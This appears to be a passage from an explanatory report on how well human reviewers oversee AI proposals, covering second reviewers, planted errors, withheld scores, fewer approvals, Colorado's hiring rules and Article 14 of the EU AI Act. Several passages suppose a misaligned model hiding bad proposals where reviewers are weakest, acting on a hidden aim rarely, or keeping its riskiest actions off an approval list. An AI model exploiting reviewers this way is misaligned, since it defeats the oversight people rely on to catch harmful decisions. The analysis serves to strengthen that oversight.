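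The judges' own confidence was more useful. Keeping only answers given with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy to 75%, but only 28% of answers met that threshold. An organisation could act on the confident answers and send the rest to someone else. The model can't set a reviewer's confidence directly, but a persuasive adviser can still inflate it. Rahman and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy less well after hearing one adviser than after a debate.

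A second reviewer helps most when the two tend to miss different things. If two reviewers each catch 80% of bad proposals on average and their misses are unrelated, together they would catch 96%. If instead both catch 88% in nine-tenths of cases and 8% in the same weak tenth, as in the earlier bank example, together they would catch 90%. They would catch 15% if a model put all its bad proposals in the weak tenth. Giving both reviewers the power to block would also nearly double the share of good proposals they wrongly reject, from 10% to 19%.

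A second reviewer therefore protects better against honest mistakes than against a model that has learned people's weaknesses. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, because a colleague's approval can anchor people just as a machine's output can. Someone with different training or access to different evidence would help more than another person reading the same screen.

### Planted cases

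Airport security has long tested screeners on the job with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the fake. The experiments that planted errors among AI proposals measured people once, and did not test whether regularly planting such cases would make reviewers better.

There is a good argument that planting known errors among the proposals would help reviewers catch real ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposals are bad, so good ones outnumber them 99 to 1. A reviewer who cares equally about both kinds of mistake should reject a proposal only on very strong evidence. Adding 50 planted errors changes the ratio to 16.5 to 1, so the same reviewer should now reject on evidence about a sixth as strong. Reviewers would also get feedback, which is rare in jobs where nobody learns the right answer for months. The drawbacks are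 more false alarms and some time spent on fake cases.

An organisation needs many planted cases to learn much about how well one person catches errors. With 100 cases and a true catch rate of 80%, the estimate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. With 10 cases, it will typically be off by about 13 points, and a rare type of error may not appear at all.

Planted cases work best for catching an AI's unintentional errors, since staff can copy the mistakes it is known to make. A model with its own aim would tend to make errors that the staff had not thought of. To test for these, a separate AI could write the planted proposals with instructions to get them approved, much as Barrit and colleagues set an adviser against physicians. Those tests would be harder and more realistic, but a hospital would have to make sure that no planted recommendation reached a patient.

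### Withheld proposals

Planting errors in some proposals tests whether reviewers catch bad ones. Hiding the proposal in a random set of cases, as in the Dane County trial, measures how much seeing a proposal changes decisions in general.

A bank that handles 10,000 applications a year could hide the score in only 500 of them and still measure the effect about as precisely as that trial did. Reviewers would also keep some practice at judging alone, which might slow the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

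Seeing the proposal may have a large effect simply because the AI is informative. The effect could also be small even if the AI is unsafe, because a model with a hidden aim might act on it in only one case in a thousand, which would barely change an average over 10,000 cases. Withholding a proposal also does not measure how the AI's earlier proposals have already influenced reviewers.

### Fewer approvals

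Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. This suggests asking people for fewer approvals and making each one matter more. No experiment described so far randomly varied the number of approvals, so this remains a proposal.

Asking reviewers to approve fewer commands helps only if enough of the bad ones are still reviewed. Suppose a shorter list of approvals triples the catch rate from 15% to 45%. Reviewers will stop more bad commands than before only if more than a third of the bad commands are still on the list. A list that kept the riskiest kinds of action, such as deleting data or sending money, would probably include that large a share of ordinary mistakes. Fixed rules or a separate system should set the list, so that a misaligned agent can't keep its worst actions off it.

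### Colorado's hiring rules

Some lawmakers have begun to ask organisations to show that their reviewers do more than sign off on decisions. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 regulates automated technology that companies use to "materially influence" important decisions, including those about job applicants. The law replaced the state's 2024 AI act, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

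In November 2026, Colorado's Attorney General adopted rules on what counts as influence. Under Rule 6.2, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the state presumes that a score, rank or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer must then show that it did not. The SCHUFA ruling instead depended on how strongly lenders drew on a score.

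Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Relevant evidence includes proof that the reviewer independently reviewed substantial other information, had enough time to do so, and had the authority and expertise to disagree. An employer can also point to a decision that went against the AI's output.

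The presumption will often be wrong about how people make decisions. BancaMia's committees, for example, hardly ever changed a provisional decision after seeing the score. The presumption makes more sense as a rule about who should produce the evidence, since only the employer knows what its managers looked at and how long they took.

But the evidence on the list mostly shows that a manager could have disagreed. The physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study had the expertise to disagree, and most still made at least one harmful decision under an AI's influence. Overrides are also weak evidence, because many of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made things worse by overriding. An employer could offer much better evidence of how much the scores mattered by hiding them from a random sample of managers.

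Colorado also gives rejected candidates a form of independent second review. If a candidate asks for a person to reconsider a covered decision, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". The new reviewer may still know that the first reviewer rejected the candidate.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney reported on 3 December that the adopted rules were not yet final, and that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation.

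### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

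Telling people about the bias is a weak remedy by itself, since warnings in the earlier experiments worked best when participants could see some of the AI's errors for themselves. A developer trying to meet the purpose of Article 14 would therefore do more by giving overseers something to check than by warning them about the bias.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The provision does not require a second person to verify a bank's credit score or an employer's ranking.

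These duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.
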